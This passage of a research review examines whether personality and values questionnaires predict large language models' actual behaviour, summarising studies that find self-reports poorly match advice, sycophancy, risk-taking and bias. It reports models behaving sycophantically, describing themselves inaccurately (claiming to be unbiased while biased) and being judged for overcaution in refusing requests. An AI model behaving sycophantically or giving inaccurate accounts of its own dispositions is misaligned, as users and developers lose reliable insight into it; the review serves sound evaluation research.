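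The comparison between models is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on where the midpoint lies. Within each trait, self-reports often failed to predict which models would show the trait more in their advice. They also predicted advice poorly within individual models, and for some traits a model's advice was less likely to follow the statements it endorsed more strongly. The study didn't compare people's self-reports with their choices, so it can't show how far the models' self-reports fall short of people's.

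### Why questionnaire answers look so consistent

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, included a human comparison based on 104 real questions, such as requests for relationship advice, each with five possible replies. People had rated how close each reply was to their own thinking and filled in questionnaires on values and the Big Five. The researchers counted a reply as agreeable if people who scored high on agreeableness identified more with it.

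They then calculated how likely each of eight open models was to produce each reply. A model that favours agreeable replies should give them higher probabilities. They averaged the log probabilities for each trait or value to build a profile of each model, and compared it with the model's questionnaire scores.

| Rankings compared | Ten values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaires | 0.74 | 0.77 |
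| Long questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The result for values is firmer than the one for personality traits, since a ranking of only five traits can change a lot by chance. People's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with, even when different participants labelled the replies. So the poor match in models isn't simply because the questionnaires and the replies have nothing in common.

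Probabilities are an imperfect measure of behaviour, however. If each token has a probability of about 0.3, adding ten tokens to a reply makes it roughly 170,000 times less likely, whatever advice it contains. When the researchers averaged over tokens to remove the effect of length, the questionnaires still agreed with each other significantly better than with the replies. But the probabilities also depend on phrasing, which adds noise that would weaken any match between the questionnaires and the replies.

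The researchers suggest that questionnaire answers are consistent partly because models can identify what each item measures. Given an item and the definition of a trait or value, models usually identified correctly whether the two belonged together. Their average scores, where 1 is perfect, were between 0.69 and 0.83 for the four questionnaires but only 0.09 for the replies.

To test this explanation, Song and colleagues made the items less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say." In the original Big Five questionnaire, the trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers. With the new wording it explained 24%, where chance alone would give about 9%. The drop for the values questionnaire was smaller and could have been due to chance. Some of the change might be because the new items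 measure the traits less well, but the result supports the idea that recognisable wording makes a model's answers look more coherent.

The same gap appeared when models answered as other people. When a prompt asked a model to answer as a member of a certain group, such as older or left-wing people, its answers to the values questionnaire usually changed in ways that resembled real differences in a European survey. The average cosine similarity was 0.60 for the longer questionnaire but −0.03 for the reply probabilities. A simulation that reproduces a group's questionnaire answers may therefore still poorly predict how the group's members would respond to a friend's problem.

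### Intentions within one conversation and across two

All these studies compared fairly general statements with behaviour in separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether models' answers would match their behaviour better if the questions were more specific and stayed in the same conversation. They ran 11 models through tasks much like those in *The Personality Illusion*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers.

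Their specific questions came from the theory of planned behaviour, in which people's intentions depend on their attitude to an action, what they think others expect, and how much control they feel they have. One item reads "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully." Each questionnaire came in two versions that described different policies, such as playing cautiously or going for larger gains.

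The table shows the correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour. The last column shows how closely a model's behaviour with the questions in view matched its behaviour in a fresh conversation under the same settings.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
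| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the average for the first three tasks was 0.40, close to the human benchmark of 0.47 for intentions. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks. *The Personality Illusion* may therefore have found so little partly because it used broad traits. The comparison with people is loose, though, because the human figure describes differences between people, while the model figure describes differences between runs of one model.

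The questions may also have influenced the behaviour. A model that has just answered questions about deferring to others when unsure may treat deference as what the user wants. The sycophancy results fit this explanation. The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly similar in the two settings (0.59), but their behaviour was unrelated to those answers once the questions were removed. A lasting disposition should still affect what a model does in a new conversation.

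The honesty result is better evidence of something lasting, because most of the link between the model's answers and its behaviour remained when it could no longer see those answers. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training shapes both. But across all the tasks, most models had no clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. The exceptions were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3-235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

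The negative correlation for implicit bias could come from the scoring, so it may not show that models become more biased when they intend to be less so. The researchers compare that apparent effect with people who try too hard to suppress a bias, but they also reversed the sign of the behaviour score depending on which policy the questions described. Suppose a model always has a bias of 0.3 and endorses unbiased judgement more strongly than going with its intuition. Its bias counts as −0.3 for the unbiased policy and +0.3 for the intuitive one, which gives a strong negative correlation even though its behaviour never changed. The model's claim to be unbiased would still be wrong, but its intentions would have no effect on its bias.

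Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of the comparisons, but it didn't restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lost it. The gap also appears when researchers change activations instead of prompts. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found that directions from trait descriptions changed self-reported risk-taking but not risky choices, while directions from a model's own choices did the reverse.

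### What a valid test for models would have to show

A useful questionnaire would have to predict behaviour in conversations that don't contain its questions. It should also work on requests and models that weren't used to choose its items. Otherwise, a good result might come from priming or from fitting the items to a particular set of models.

Researchers could start from behaviour by collecting replies to many kinds of request, having people rate them, and finding the main ways in which models differ. They could then look for questions whose answers predict those differences. Direct questions and scenarios about the same quality should also rank models in a similar order, which they didn't do in Contreras's questionnaire.

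Human ratings should be the main criterion until model judges have been shown to agree with people on the quality being rated. The study would also need more models. Contreras estimates that about 50 would give it an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40.

An experiment could give stronger evidence than correlations. If researchers trained one copy of a model to refuse more requests, its guardedness score should rise and its scores for unrelated traits stay about the same. The same experiment could test a method that reads traits from activations instead of answers.

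Even a valid questionnaire may not be worth using on a model. A ten-minute questionnaire can save weeks of observing a person, but observing a model takes much less work. Contreras collected 9,000 questionnaire answers from each model but only 100 replies to users. Rating the replies takes time, but a developer who wants to know whether a model is overcautious would do better to read them, unless the questionnaire can predict something the replies don't show.
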